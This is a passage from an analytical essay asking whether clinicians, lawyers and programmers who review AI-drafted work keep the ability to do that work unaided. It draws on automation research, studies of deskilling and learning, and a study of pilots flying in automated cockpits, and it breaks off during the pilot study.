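# Whether skill at reviewing AI output can replace the skill to do the work unaided

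## Reviewing and doing as two skills, and three ways the tool can fail

In a growing number of workplaces, an AI system produces the first version of professional work, and a person checks it, corrects it and answers for it. Lawyers review contracts this way, and doctors review diagnoses. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a Google figure that AI generates about three-quarters of the company's new code, up from about half in late 2025, with engineers approving it. The arrangement usually rests on the assumption that the person who checks the work can also take it over when the AI system fails. Automation researchers have long asked whether practice at checking leaves someone able to do that, but the question is fairly new in the professions.

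*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system, g-AMIE, that divides medical work between an AI and a physician. g-AMIE interviews a patient by text. It takes a history, forms a provisional list of possible diagnoses (a differential), and asks questions to narrow the list until its confidence is high or it reaches a turn limit. Then it writes a structured note and a draft message to the patient. A physician reads these beside the full transcript, edits them, and either signs off the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. In a trial with patient actors and 60 scenarios, g-AMIE's drafts were better than those of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career doctors working under the same restrictions, though Vedadi and colleagues think the set-up probably understates what clinicians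 can do.

Something similar is already on sale. Akido (2026), an American clinic company, announced in July that it was extending its ScopeAI software across 100 clinics to give physicians a "diagnostic head start". Web Summit's *Solving humanity’s healthcare crisis means turning to AI* describes the company's own demonstration, in which a physician reviews and modifies the draft care plan.

Imagine a doctor who has worked like this for two years and is good at it. Most days she reads a note, compares it with the transcript, changes a dose or adds a test, and signs.

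On Monday the system misdiagnoses a 61-year-old man's angina as acid reflux. He complained of indigestion, but the system's interview didn't cover whether the discomfort comes on when he climbs stairs. The draft note includes a sensible plan for treating reflux, and every line agrees with the transcript. To catch the error, the doctor has to notice the missing question, so she needs her own idea of what an interview about indigestion should cover.

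On Tuesday the system is down, and a woman comes into the clinic feeling dizzy. The cause could be her inner ear, her heart rhythm, a new blood-pressure tablet or a stroke. The doctor has to decide which to pursue, what to ask and when she has asked enough. She has approved dozens of notes about dizziness but hasn't started one herself in two years.

On Wednesday the system is running, but the patient is a nine-week-old baby with a fever. The system's makers validated it only for adults, so the clinic does not use it on children. Again she has no draft, and this time she has not seen a similar case in her two years of reviewing.

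On Tuesday and Wednesday she needs the *original skill*, the ability to take a case from raw material to a sound result without the AI system. She has been practising *review competence*, the ability to judge, correct and approve what an AI system has produced. The two overlap, since both draw on medical knowledge and a doctor who reads a transcript closely is doing some diagnosing. They differ most clearly in *framing*, which means deciding what the problem is, which facts matter and which explanations to consider, before any draft exists. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, points out that in an undifferentiated diagnostic encounter the clinician constructs the problem as the encounter goes on. In the g-AMIE workflow, most of that construction is over before the physician opens the file, and she can revisit the framing but isn't required to.

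The *substitution claim* is that review competence is enough to do what the original skill did when the AI system fails.

### Does she know, and does she have a draft?

Singh and colleagues list the same three situations for programmers: the code is wrong, the request falls outside the model's training data, or the assistant is unavailable. These situations differ in whether the person knows that the tool has failed and whether there is a draft to start from.

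| Failure | Does she know? | Is there a draft? | What she has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent error (a wrong output with no warning) | No | Yes, a wrong one | Doubt a finished result, find the fault, repair it |
| Outage (a known period without the system) | Yes | No | Frame and finish a case of a familiar kind |
| Uncovered case (no suitable system, or outside what its makers validated it for) | Only if someone has marked the limit | None if the system stays off, an unreliable one if it runs anyway | Recognise the limit, then frame and finish a case she may never have seen drafted |

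The question about the draft matters because people make different mistakes when a suggestion is wrong than when it is missing. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, studied what people do the first time a previously correct decision aid fails. They distinguished incorrect advice, which triggers *automation bias*, from missing advice, where the problem is complacency. Automation bias means following an automated suggestion, or missing what the automation fails to flag, without adequate checking.

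An outage and a case the tool doesn't cover can look alike to a doctor, since either way she has a patient and no AI output to review. But an outage is temporary, so she may be able to treat what is urgent and book the rest for later. Waiting will not make a system designed for adults suitable for a baby.

The uncovered case is also the least stable of the three, because it becomes a silent error for the reviewer if the tool produces a fluent draft with no warning. Wednesday's case was clear only because the clinic had a rule about children. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) contrasts aircraft autoland systems, which pilots may not use outside certified limits on crosswind and other conditions, with generative AI, which can be confidently wrong and give no alert. Greengrass adds that it is hard to set limits for a general-purpose system because its cases are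 so varied, and that a low confidence score does not settle whether the system suits the case. Had the clinic used a general chatbot, the doctor would probably have received a fluent note about the baby.

The economic treatment of the subject is weak on errors that go unnoticed. In Singh and colleagues' model, an AI system has a single probability of failing, and the worker does the task when it fails. That describes an outage well, but it is a poor description of a tool that gives a wrong answer while seeming to work, because nobody takes over. A clinic whose doctors are excellent unaided could still send a man with angina home with antacids.

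### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known case against the substitution claim is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Bainbridge, which discusses process plants, with examples from flight decks. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can. Operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. They must also watch the automatic system and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it goes wrong. Bainbridge gives several reasons to expect trouble, and it helps to consider them separately because some may hold even if others do not.

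One problem is that skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects until the output swings around the target. A formerly experienced operator who has since only monitored the process may now be inexperienced again. People also recall knowledge more efficiently when they use it often. To invent a strategy for an unusual situation, operators need an understanding that develops only through using their knowledge and getting feedback on whether it worked. Classroom teaching without practical exercises does not provide this. The loss of skill is made worse by the fact that operators usually take over when something is already wrong and they need more skill than on an average day.

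Even a fully practised person who takes over suddenly also lacks an up-to-date understanding of the situation. Operators who ran a plant manually kept track of what it was doing and where it was heading, and they sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to catch up. This hardly matters for the doctor on Tuesday, because she sees the dizzy woman from the start. It would matter a good deal if the system went down halfway through a morning, after it had already interviewed thirty people.

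Monitoring is itself difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also calls monitoring an "impossible task" because a company installs automatic control that outperforms the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is performing properly. He cannot check its decisions as fast as it makes them, so he can only judge whether they look acceptable, and it is unclear what standard he should use.

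Finally, she reports concern that the automated plants of 1983 were "riding on their skills", meaning the skills of operators who had mostly run plants by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. If that is right, early success with human supervision is poor evidence that supervision will keep working. In the g-AMIE trial, for example, Vedadi and colleagues recruited overseeing physicians with at least five years of experience and a record of supervising others. That is a reasonable way to run such a trial, but it cannot show how well someone without that history would oversee the system.

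The half-hour limit probably carries over least to a professional at a desk. The plant operator stared at a display on which nothing changed, while the doctor gets a new document every few minutes and has to act on it. She also has more time than a man beside an unstable reactor, and Bainbridge herself concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when nobody is hurrying them. The claim that working knowledge grows only through use and feedback carries over best, but there is a dispute about what counts as use. A doctor who checks notes against transcripts, disagrees with some of them and later hears how the patients fared is using her knowledge and getting feedback on it. Bainbridge's conclusion holds for review work if she must produce diagnoses herself to keep the original skill, but not if this kind of reviewing is enough.

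Recent writers mostly take the second view. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) restate the irony for AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". The World Economic Forum's opinion piece *The oversight paradox* (July 2026) applies the same reasoning to the EU's AI Act and other rules that rely on human oversight, and asks whether the human in the loop could still do the job without the AI. Both are position pieces that give good reasons to worry, but neither directly tests whether a practised reviewer can finish a case alone.

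### The reviewer who once did the work and the reviewer who never did

The story so far leaves open whether the doctor practised for fifteen years before the system arrived or qualified the month it was switched on. Her record of approvals might look much the same either way, but the risk she runs is different.

If she once worked unaided, the risk is *deskilling*, the loss of a skill a person once had, through lack of use. The word has a second meaning that causes confusion. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, begin with deskilling as a fall in the level of skill that a task requires, and then apply the word to the erosion of a clinician's own independent reasoning. A job can become easier without the person in it becoming any worse, and only the erosion of the person's ability bears on the substitution claim. The World Economic Forum piece has an example outside medicine,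 a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and at some point loses the feel for a strategic omission. (Researchers had already measured a loss of this general kind among endoscopists in 2025.)

A clinician who starts with the AI system on risks *never-skilling*, which means failing to acquire a skill because the system did the work through which people learn it. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, 2025) calls this "upskilling inhibition". The newsletter samirgrovermd gives the hypothetical example of a trainee who performs nearly all her early colonoscopies with computer-aided detection running, and contrasts her with experts who learned to search the bowel unaided and later changed their habits. *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (Berzin and Topol, 2025) lists deskilling, never-skilling and a third risk, mis-skilling, in which a clinician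 learns the system's errors or biases as if they were sound practice.

When deskilling is severe, Greengrass notes, a deskilled clinician and a never-skilled one may look the same on a single test without AI, because neither can recall the relevant pattern. He predicts that the deskilled clinician would recover quickly with re-exposure, while the never-skilled one would have no such head start. Memory research suggests that people relearn faster what they once knew, even when they can no longer recall it. His prediction is still a hypothesis for clinical work, but if it is right, a week of refresher practice might restore the deskilled clinician's ability and do very little for the never-skilled one.

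Greengrass argues that never-skilling can happen even to an experienced clinician, for one kind of presentation, if the AI system supplied the answer each time before she had worked it out. Our doctor could be competent with indigestion, out of practice with dizziness and a beginner with feverish infants. Greengrass also suspects that people rely on the system most in unfamiliar and ambiguous cases, which are the ones they could learn the most from.

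### Three strengths of the substitution claim

People who say that reviewers can step in when the AI system fails may mean quite different things, and evidence that refutes one version of the claim may not refute another.

The strongest claim is that a reviewer can do the work unaided as well as someone who has practised doing it. It implies that, without the system, a doctor who had spent two years reviewing its output would handle the dizzy woman's case as well as a colleague who had spent those years seeing patients unaided. An institution assumes this if it counts its reviewers as full replacements in a contingency plan.

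A more modest version requires only that she can bring the case to a safe holding point. She needs to know that a baby with a fever at nine weeks must go to hospital today, even if she can't tell what is causing it, and she needs to get the child there. A programmer might restore the last working version of the software, and a lawyer might advise the client not to sign yet. For industrial processes, Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where shutdown is simple and cheap. If a process has to be stabilised instead, as with an aircraft in the air, operators can sometimes gain time with responses they have practised until they are second nature, which takes frequent sessions on a realistic simulator. If a failure unfolds within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do, and Bainbridge says that if nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should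 not be built. Whether this version is workable therefore depends heavily on the kind of work. Even where a holding point exists, someone has to recognise that the case needs one, and on Monday the doctor had no reason to think it did.

In the organisational form, perhaps most reviewers could not manage alone, but the clinic as a whole copes because it has a few people who can and a way of getting cases to them. Singh and colleagues treat this as a decision for the firm, which has to choose how much human skill to keep in *reserve* for when the AI system fails. This version is the easiest to believe, but the people in reserve need the original skill, so review competence then depends on that skill instead of replacing it. Bainbridge also saw that a supervisor whom the operator calls for help will be no better placed if he has not been practising either. Some failures also demand more of a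 reserve than others. Two experienced colleagues might be able to handle uncovered cases, which may arrive one at a time, but an outage takes the system away from every reviewer in the building at once.

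## Whether practice at reviewing builds the ability to do the work

A junior lawyer used to spend days on a research memo, finding a citation for every sentence, before a senior colleague put the useful parts into a brief. Fortune (2025) reports one lawyer's account, in which an AI system now writes the draft, which he considers generally better, and the junior checks the facts, edits, and still answers for every citation. Juniors who work this way may not learn to write a memo themselves, as they once did over years of drafting. Cline (2026), in *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?*, argues that AI-assisted practice disrupts the ways lawyers acquire expertise, including constructive drafting and associative research.

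Reviewing is also practice. Someone who checks five hundred memos gets better at something, but the claim that skill at reviewing can replace the skill to do the work holds only if they also get better at writing memos.

### What a reviewer practises

The table breaks the work on the dizzy woman from the clinic into parts. It compares a doctor who sees her with no draft and a doctor who reviews a finished note about her.

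| Operation | With no draft | Reviewing a draft | Does reviewing exercise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Sees that the symptoms fit a known pattern | Sees that the note fits a known pattern, or that something is off | Yes, constantly |
| Comparing | Weighs the inner ear against the heart rhythm | Weighs the listed explanations against the transcript | Yes, among the explanations listed |
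| Recalling | Brings possible causes to mind unprompted | Reads them on the page | Little |
| Generating | Forms the list, the questions and the plan | Adds something if she suspects a gap | Occasionally |
| Sequencing | Decides what to ask first, and what to ask next given the answer | Reads questions the system has already asked | Hardly at all |
| Deciding when to stop | Judges that she knows enough to act | Judges that she has checked enough to sign | Yes, but it is a different judgement |

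The reviewer gets plenty of practice at recognising and comparing answers, but much less at recalling them. Recognising an answer is easier than producing it, so a person can pass a multiple-choice exam in a language they can't speak. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarises research showing that practice that feels harder, because people have to retrieve things from memory and correct their own errors, often produces more durable learning than practice that goes smoothly. If that holds here, some of the effort the draft saves the doctor would have taught her.

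Greengrass suggests that a clinician used to step-by-step prompts from an AI system may keep reasoning one step at a time when the prompts are gone, instead of planning the sequence ahead. The clinician would then lack practice at planning and also have a habit that works badly without the tool.

Varone, Bolici and Crowston (2026), in *From Learning-by-Doing to Doing-Without-Learning*, divide work with AI into framing the problem, prompting the system, interpreting its output and verifying it. They argue that skills grow mainly during framing and verifying. A programmer who writes her own prompts still has to do some framing. A physician who receives a g-AMIE note is left mostly with verifying, so on this account she loses framing as an occasion for learning. The paper is conceptual and offers propositions for others to test, but if they hold, reviewing may teach much more in some workplaces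 than in others.

A conscientious doctor can also practise more than the table suggests if she reads only the transcript and writes her own list of causes before looking at the draft diagnosis. She then practises recalling and generating, but gets much less practice at sequencing questions, because the system chose them.

### Students who learned by reviewing

The best evidence that reviewing builds the ability to do the work comes from writing classes. Lundstrom and Baker (*To Give Is Better Than to Receive*, 2009) studied 91 students in nine classes for people learning to write in English. Some students spent the term reviewing other people's papers and got no peer comments on their own. Others received comments and learned how to use them, but reviewed nothing. The reviewers' writing improved more, especially at the lower of the two proficiency levels.

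In *Learning by Reviewing*, Cho and MacArthur (2011) randomly assigned physics undergraduates to rate and comment on other students' papers, to read such papers without reviewing them, or to do neither. Those who reviewed went on to write better papers than those who only read. So the benefit came from judging the papers and putting those judgements into words, not just from seeing more examples.

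These results support the substitution claim, since both studies measured the students' own writing and not their skill as reviewers. But they may not apply to the clinic, for two reasons. First, the students were also writing for their courses, so the studies show that reviewing helps when added to doing the work, but not what happens when it replaces doing the work for two years. Second, a classmate's paper is full of visible mistakes that the reviewer might make herself, while an AI draft may be better than anything she could produce, with an occasional serious error in fluent prose. She may also approve forty AI drafts in a row without having to explain any of her judgements.

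Research on worked examples, which are problems set out with their full solutions, gives a second argument for transfer. Sweller and Cooper (1985), in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*, found that beginners who studied such examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors than beginners who had spent the time solving problems. This suggests that people can learn without struggling on their own. The usual explanation is that a beginner who searches for a solution has little attention left for noticing how the solution works.

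Sweller and Cooper found this advantage only on problems with the same structure as the examples, which is encouraging for an outage but much less so for an uncovered case. *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviews evidence that the advantage also shrinks as learners gain experience and eventually becomes a disadvantage, so that people who know the basics do better by solving problems themselves. If reviewing works like studying examples, it would be most useful to a first-year trainee and least useful to the nearly competent one whom the clinic hopes to leave in charge next year.

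But a draft from an AI system is a poor worked example. A textbook author has checked the solution and ordered the steps to teach, whereas a clinical draft may be wrong, and the reviewer has to find out whether it is. Varone and colleagues point out that novices often lack the knowledge to notice a subtle inconsistency or an omitted constraint, even when they intend to check. So beginners, who gain the most from correct examples, are also the least able to tell which examples are correct.

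### People who can judge but not do

In *Action Anticipation and Motor Resonance in Elite Basketball Players*, Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008) showed elite players, coaches and sports journalists, and novices films of free throws, cut off at different moments, and asked them to predict whether the ball would go in. The players predicted more accurately than the coaches and journalists, who had also watched an enormous number of shots but did not practise shooting. The players could do so from the shooter's body, before the ball had left the hand.

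This is good evidence that watching did not give people everything that playing did, even for a task that only required judging. It is weaker evidence about doctors, because the groups were small, elite players may have had unusual perceptual abilities to begin with, and much of what they knew about a free throw was how the movement feels. Diagnosing dizziness from a conversation involves nothing quite like that.

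Surgery is closer to the professional case. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, describes Beane's 2019 study of robotic surgery, in which the expert at the console controlled the procedure and no longer needed much help from trainees. Trainees in the room had a good view of the expert's work, but watching wasn't enough for them to learn to operate. The approved ways of learning stopped working, and some trainees found other ways to practise.

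Collins and Evans, two sociologists of science, give the most careful account of the expertise someone in this position can have. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), they distinguish *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work of a field, from *interactional expertise*, a mastery of the field's language that people acquire by talking at length with its practitioners. Someone with interactional expertise can follow an argument between specialists, make sensible technical judgements and understand their jokes, but still be unable to run an experiment.

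Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) tested the idea in *Experiments with Interactional Expertise*, using a version of the imitation game. A judge who has a particular expertise puts written questions to two hidden people, one who shares it and one who is pretending to, and tries to tell them apart. Colour-blind people could usually pass as people with normal colour vision, having lived their whole lives among people who talk about colour. People without perfect pitch were much worse at pretending to have it, since few of them had grown up talking with people who do. Collins also took the test after decades of studying gravitational-wave physicists. Of nine researchers in that field who compared his answers with a real physicist's, seven could not decide and two picked Collins as the physicist.

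Collins acquired real judgement about physics without building a detector, so people can become competent judges of work they have never done. This gives some support to advocates of review work, but it should worry anyone who relies on the substitution claim, because it shows that fluent judgement is possible without the ability to do the work. It also means that a clinic could not tell which of its doctors can do the work and which can only judge it by discussing cases with them, however searching the discussion.

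Collins gained his expertise by talking with people who did the work and could correct his misunderstandings. A reviewer who works mainly with drafts has fewer of these conversations, and if all her colleagues are reviewers too, there may eventually be nobody who does the work for her to talk to.

In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) argue that a new "orchestration expertise" is emerging, in which people guide, assess and answer for work that they may not be able to do themselves. They are probably right that this is a skill and that some people are much better at it than others. But they also say that people have historically developed the judgement it requires through earlier practice, and that AI may be eroding the entry-level jobs where they got that practice.

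Translation ought to offer a direct test, since many professional translators have spent years correcting machine output, a job known as post-editing. But researchers have mostly measured how long editing takes and how good the result is, not how well the same translators work without a draft. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) compared finished texts and found that post-edited translations were simpler than translations made from scratch and followed the patterns of the source language more closely. This suggests that a draft influences what the editor writes, but the comparison can't show whether that influence continues when the editor later translates without one.

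Yao cites a similar result from advertising. Experts produced worse ads when a language model drafted the copy, but non-experts produced better ones when it gave feedback on their own drafts.

### What people learned when an AI did some of the work

The AI experiment most relevant to reviewing is a small trial run by the AI company Anthropic and reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). It studied how software developers learn an unfamiliar tool. According to Anthropic's account, the 52 participants were mostly junior developers who regularly used the programming language Python but did not know Trio, a library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and one group had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

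The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily have been chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a future reviewer would need most. The participants without AI had run into more errors while working, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that these participants learned by fixing them.

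Results varied widely around the average. The researchers used screen recordings to sort people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant. The table's last column compares each style of use with something a reviewer might do.

| Style of use | People | Average score | Closest equivalent in review work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | A careful review |
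| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | Reading a draft along with its reasons |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | None: they did the work with a tutor |
| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 39% | Signing without reading |
| Started alone, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | Signing without reading, after a good start |
| Had the assistant debug and check the code | 4 | 24% | Asking the tool to review itself |

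The two people who behaved most like careful reviewers got the highest scores, above those who wrote the code themselves. This is only weak evidence that reviewing builds skill, because the group was so small and its members chose to work that way. People who ask follow-up questions when a researcher has told them to hurry might do well on any quiz.

Another problem with using the table to support the substitution claim is that the quiz focused on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts. The researchers chose these because they considered them the most important skills for overseeing AI. A high score therefore shows that someone could probably review Trio code, but it is weaker evidence that she could write it from scratch.

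The low scores are easier to interpret, at least as a warning. Pasting in code unread is delegation, so it isn't evidence about reviewing. In an office, however, delegation and reviewing can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic notes that the two people with the top scores worked in nearly the same way as the four who delegated everything, except that they used the assistant to check their own understanding. An office's log of approvals would look the same for both groups.

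Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, studied the reverse question of whether doing the work makes people better at reviewing it. Their 35 participants, who were students, academics and professional developers, wrote one short piece of code alone and produced another with an AI chat. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces, and in a third that the participants had never seen, and asked the participants to find them. On average, people found 11% more errors in code they had written themselves than in code they had generated with the chat, and they finished 20% faster. People who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

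The tasks were small, a single function each, and the averages are modest, but the result fits the basketball study even though the work wasn't physical. People checking their own work remember what they meant it to do and why, which a reviewer of someone else's draft has to work out from the draft.

#### Tutors, feedback and essays

Larger trials come from education, and most of them don't test reviewing. In the best known, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave about a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Fan reports that students with a plain GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but then 17% worse on an exam they took unaided. Another group used the same model with instructions to give teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. Those students did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam.

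The plain tutor made delegation easy, since a student could simply ask for the answer. The guarded tutor kept the student doing the problem. Neither group had the job of judging finished solutions, so the trial can't tell us whether judging them would have taught anything. It does show how misleading good assisted work can be. Anyone who looked only at the practice problems would have concluded that the plain tutor was a great success. Some writers on medical training call this *false proficiency*: a person looks capable because the tool is supplying the capability. Crowston, one of the researchers behind the framing-and-verifying account, describes people who perform well because they are "basically borrowing skills from the AI" in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*

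AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic such as gene editing and write an essay about it. Students in half the rooms could use AI. They scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other students on a test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, both times without any help. They also wrote better essays without help a week later.

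The students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, yet they still wrote better essays afterwards, which complicates the case for doing everything oneself. But the shift was only about five percentage points, and most of those who used the AI had it explain things. The 9% of users who mainly had it write for them submitted better-rated essays in the first session, but this advantage was gone a week later. Here too, users had chosen how to use the AI rather than being assigned a style.

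Fan's position paper sets these trials beside others and sorts them by what the researchers randomised. It doesn't pool the results statistically, but the sorting is valuable. In trials totalling 1,222 people, AI help improved immediate performance and harmed later unaided performance, mostly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In a trial of 120 people, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In a trial of 968, people practised writing with empathy while an AI evaluated their attempts, and they improved by nearly one standard deviation, a very large effect.

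That last trial reverses the arrangement in the clinic, because there the person produced the work and the AI reviewed it.

Fan concludes that results vary with who does the thinking, but that no trial has randomised this directly. Researchers assigned people a type of tool, or access to one, and watched what they did with it. None of the trials, as Fan describes them, had one group review AI drafts while another did the same work unaided, and then tested both on new cases. The argument that reviewing doesn't build skill therefore rests partly on evidence about people who delegated the work to AI, and those who think reviewing can replace unaided skill can fairly object to that.

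Yao makes the same objection in principle, saying that people who delegate a task can still learn through review and critique, provided they keep up the effort of practising. His own data show how hard it is to tell whether they do. He followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site where people practise competitive programming, and looked for traces of AI help, such as more problems solved at the first attempt. Ordinary users with stronger traces improved slightly more slowly. Among those who reached a major contest that bans AI, a shift towards such traces was associated with better team scores, though the evidence is borderline. Yao's explanation is that people who used AI to support their practice had got through the AI-free qualifying rounds and people who used it instead of practising had not, even though the two groups looked similar in the practice records alone.

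### When reviewing teaches

Reviewers learn from their judgements only if they find out whether they were right. If a doctor corrects a good draft unnecessarily or approves a bad one, the file won't show her mistake. A man whose angina was misdiagnosed as indigestion may go to a different hospital, and she will still think the diagnosis was correct. Someone who writes a program and sees it crash gets better feedback, and sooner.

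Explanation seems to help, judging by the physics students who had to comment and the few developers who asked questions about their code. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 15 programmers in which those who checked frequently understood the code better, although the AI assistant itself had not improved understanding. Who produces the explanation probably matters a good deal. A doctor who writes down why she rejects the reflux diagnosis has to retrieve and organise what she knows. Greengrass warns that if the system supplies the reasons, she has one more output to verify, and the reasons may not reflect how the system reached its answer.

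Telling people to reflect is not enough, at least for beginners. In a semester-long trial of 329 students that Fan describes, those who received direct advice had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who received only prompts to reflect on it. Many novices given these prompts did not manage to turn them into revisions. A pop-up asking "Are you sure?" would therefore probably teach a reviewer very little.

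Effort is the condition that workplaces are most likely to remove, because they bought the tool to save effort. Varone and colleagues interviewed 16 university staff and students who write research software with AI. Nearly all of them mentioned the importance of verification without being asked, but one admitted to not looking into the code until the results failed "a sniff test". This is a sensible way to save time, but on most days it gives the person practice at judging whether results look plausible rather than at reading code.

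What people learn from reviewing may also depend on what they already know. Varone and colleagues expect outcomes to vary most among people with intermediate knowledge, who can sense that an output is off but struggle to say why. They may learn quickly if they pursue the discrepancy, but they stop improving if they defer to the system. A three-month trial with patent lawyers partly supports this. Autor's registration of the trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes a tool for both drafting and critiquing patent claims, so the lawyers did not only review. According to *Human Advancement* (2026), from the newsletter The Signal, the trial involved 133 lawyers at 11 firms, and those who had used AI outperformed the rest by about a third of a standard deviation on a final task without it.

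Nearly all of that lasting gain went to senior lawyers, who had learned to draft patent claims long before they had AI tools. Junior lawyers had improved most while using the tool, but they showed no average gain on the unaided task. Yao reports that their scores were more often either good or poor than those of juniors who had never had the tool, and that the researchers think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

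## How the original skill fades when reviewing replaces it

The trial with patent lawyers lasted only three months, but a clinic or law firm that switches to reviewing expects its staff to keep their original skill for years. If our doctor practised for fifteen years before the system arrived, she had her full skill when she started reviewing. How much of it she still has two years later depends on which parts fade without use and whether reviewing slows the loss.

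### What fades first

Armies have worried about fading skills for decades because, as MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) points out, soldiers must be ready for some tasks they may never perform for real.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues as finding that people lose unused skills faster if the task is mainly mental or demands accuracy, and more slowly if it is physical. After ten years without practising either, someone can usually still ride a bicycle but may have forgotten how to do long division.

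Flying requires both hand-eye skills and mental skills, which can fade at different rates. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying, and tested them four months later. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps they had done, picturing where the aircraft was, and doing mental arithmetic.

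Diagnosing dizziness or drafting a contract takes almost no hand skill, and the result has to be accurate. On this evidence, professionals who stop doing such work would probably lose the ability fairly quickly. But Mengelkoch's pilots stopped completely, while a reviewer still sees cases all day. People who stayed at work and supervised a machine are a more useful comparison.

### Pilots who supervised the automation

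Casner and colleagues tested 16 such people, all Boeing 747-400 pilots at American carriers. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each, mostly in highly automated aircraft. An autopilot and an automatic throttle can move the controls for the pilots, and a display called the flight director works out which control movements to make. A flight management computer follows a route the pilots enter before departure and shows their position on a map. A warning system identifies failed instruments.

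Standard procedure required these pilots to review the computer's work. They had to check its calculation of where to start the descent against a rough calculation of their own, and consult a chart when it took up a new course. If careful checking preserves the original skill, they should have kept theirs.

Each pilot spent about five hours in a simulator, flying into an airport that most of them didn't know. The copilot, who was working with the researchers, carried out routine tasks when asked but gave no advice and did not mention anything that looked wrong.

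The pilots' hand skills had held up well. All 16 had learned to fly from the basic instruments alone, but only two still practised it even sometimes. On the way in to the airport, neither the level of automation nor recent practice made a significant difference to how well they kept to their course, speed and altitude. They had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing, which is a busy moment. Flying from the basic instruments, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets, against 2 of 32 with the flight director's guidance. (These are the counts in the paper's table of results. Its text states the comparison the other way round.)

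Then the researchers took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacon, which all of them had once learned to do but none had practised recently. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, and 15 flew to it without difficulty, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud, and then failed to descend to it. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who can't see the runway must give up the landing, three went below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Casner and colleagues attribute the serious errors to pilots failing to keep checking the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

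In the last part of the test, the researchers secretly switched off the warning system and made instruments fail. The pilots nearly always noticed and said so. When an altimeter lagged, only 11 of the 16 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong, 15 slowed down or pitched up far enough to set off the stall warning, and half had trouble recovering. This failure was hard to handle because the pilots had no correct reading for comparison. Still, pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others. The researchers suspect that such training covers a few familiar failures and does not prepare people for others.

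Casner told Inside Science that keeping a picture of the flight in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work". A doctor has to do something similar. She will probably remember how to order a heart tracing, which is like tuning the beacon. Deciding what to ask the dizzy woman next, based on the woman's last answer, is more like navigating, and the system has chosen every question for two years.

#### Did the pilots who paid attention keep the skill?

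About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the computer navigated and 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also tended to make more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors.

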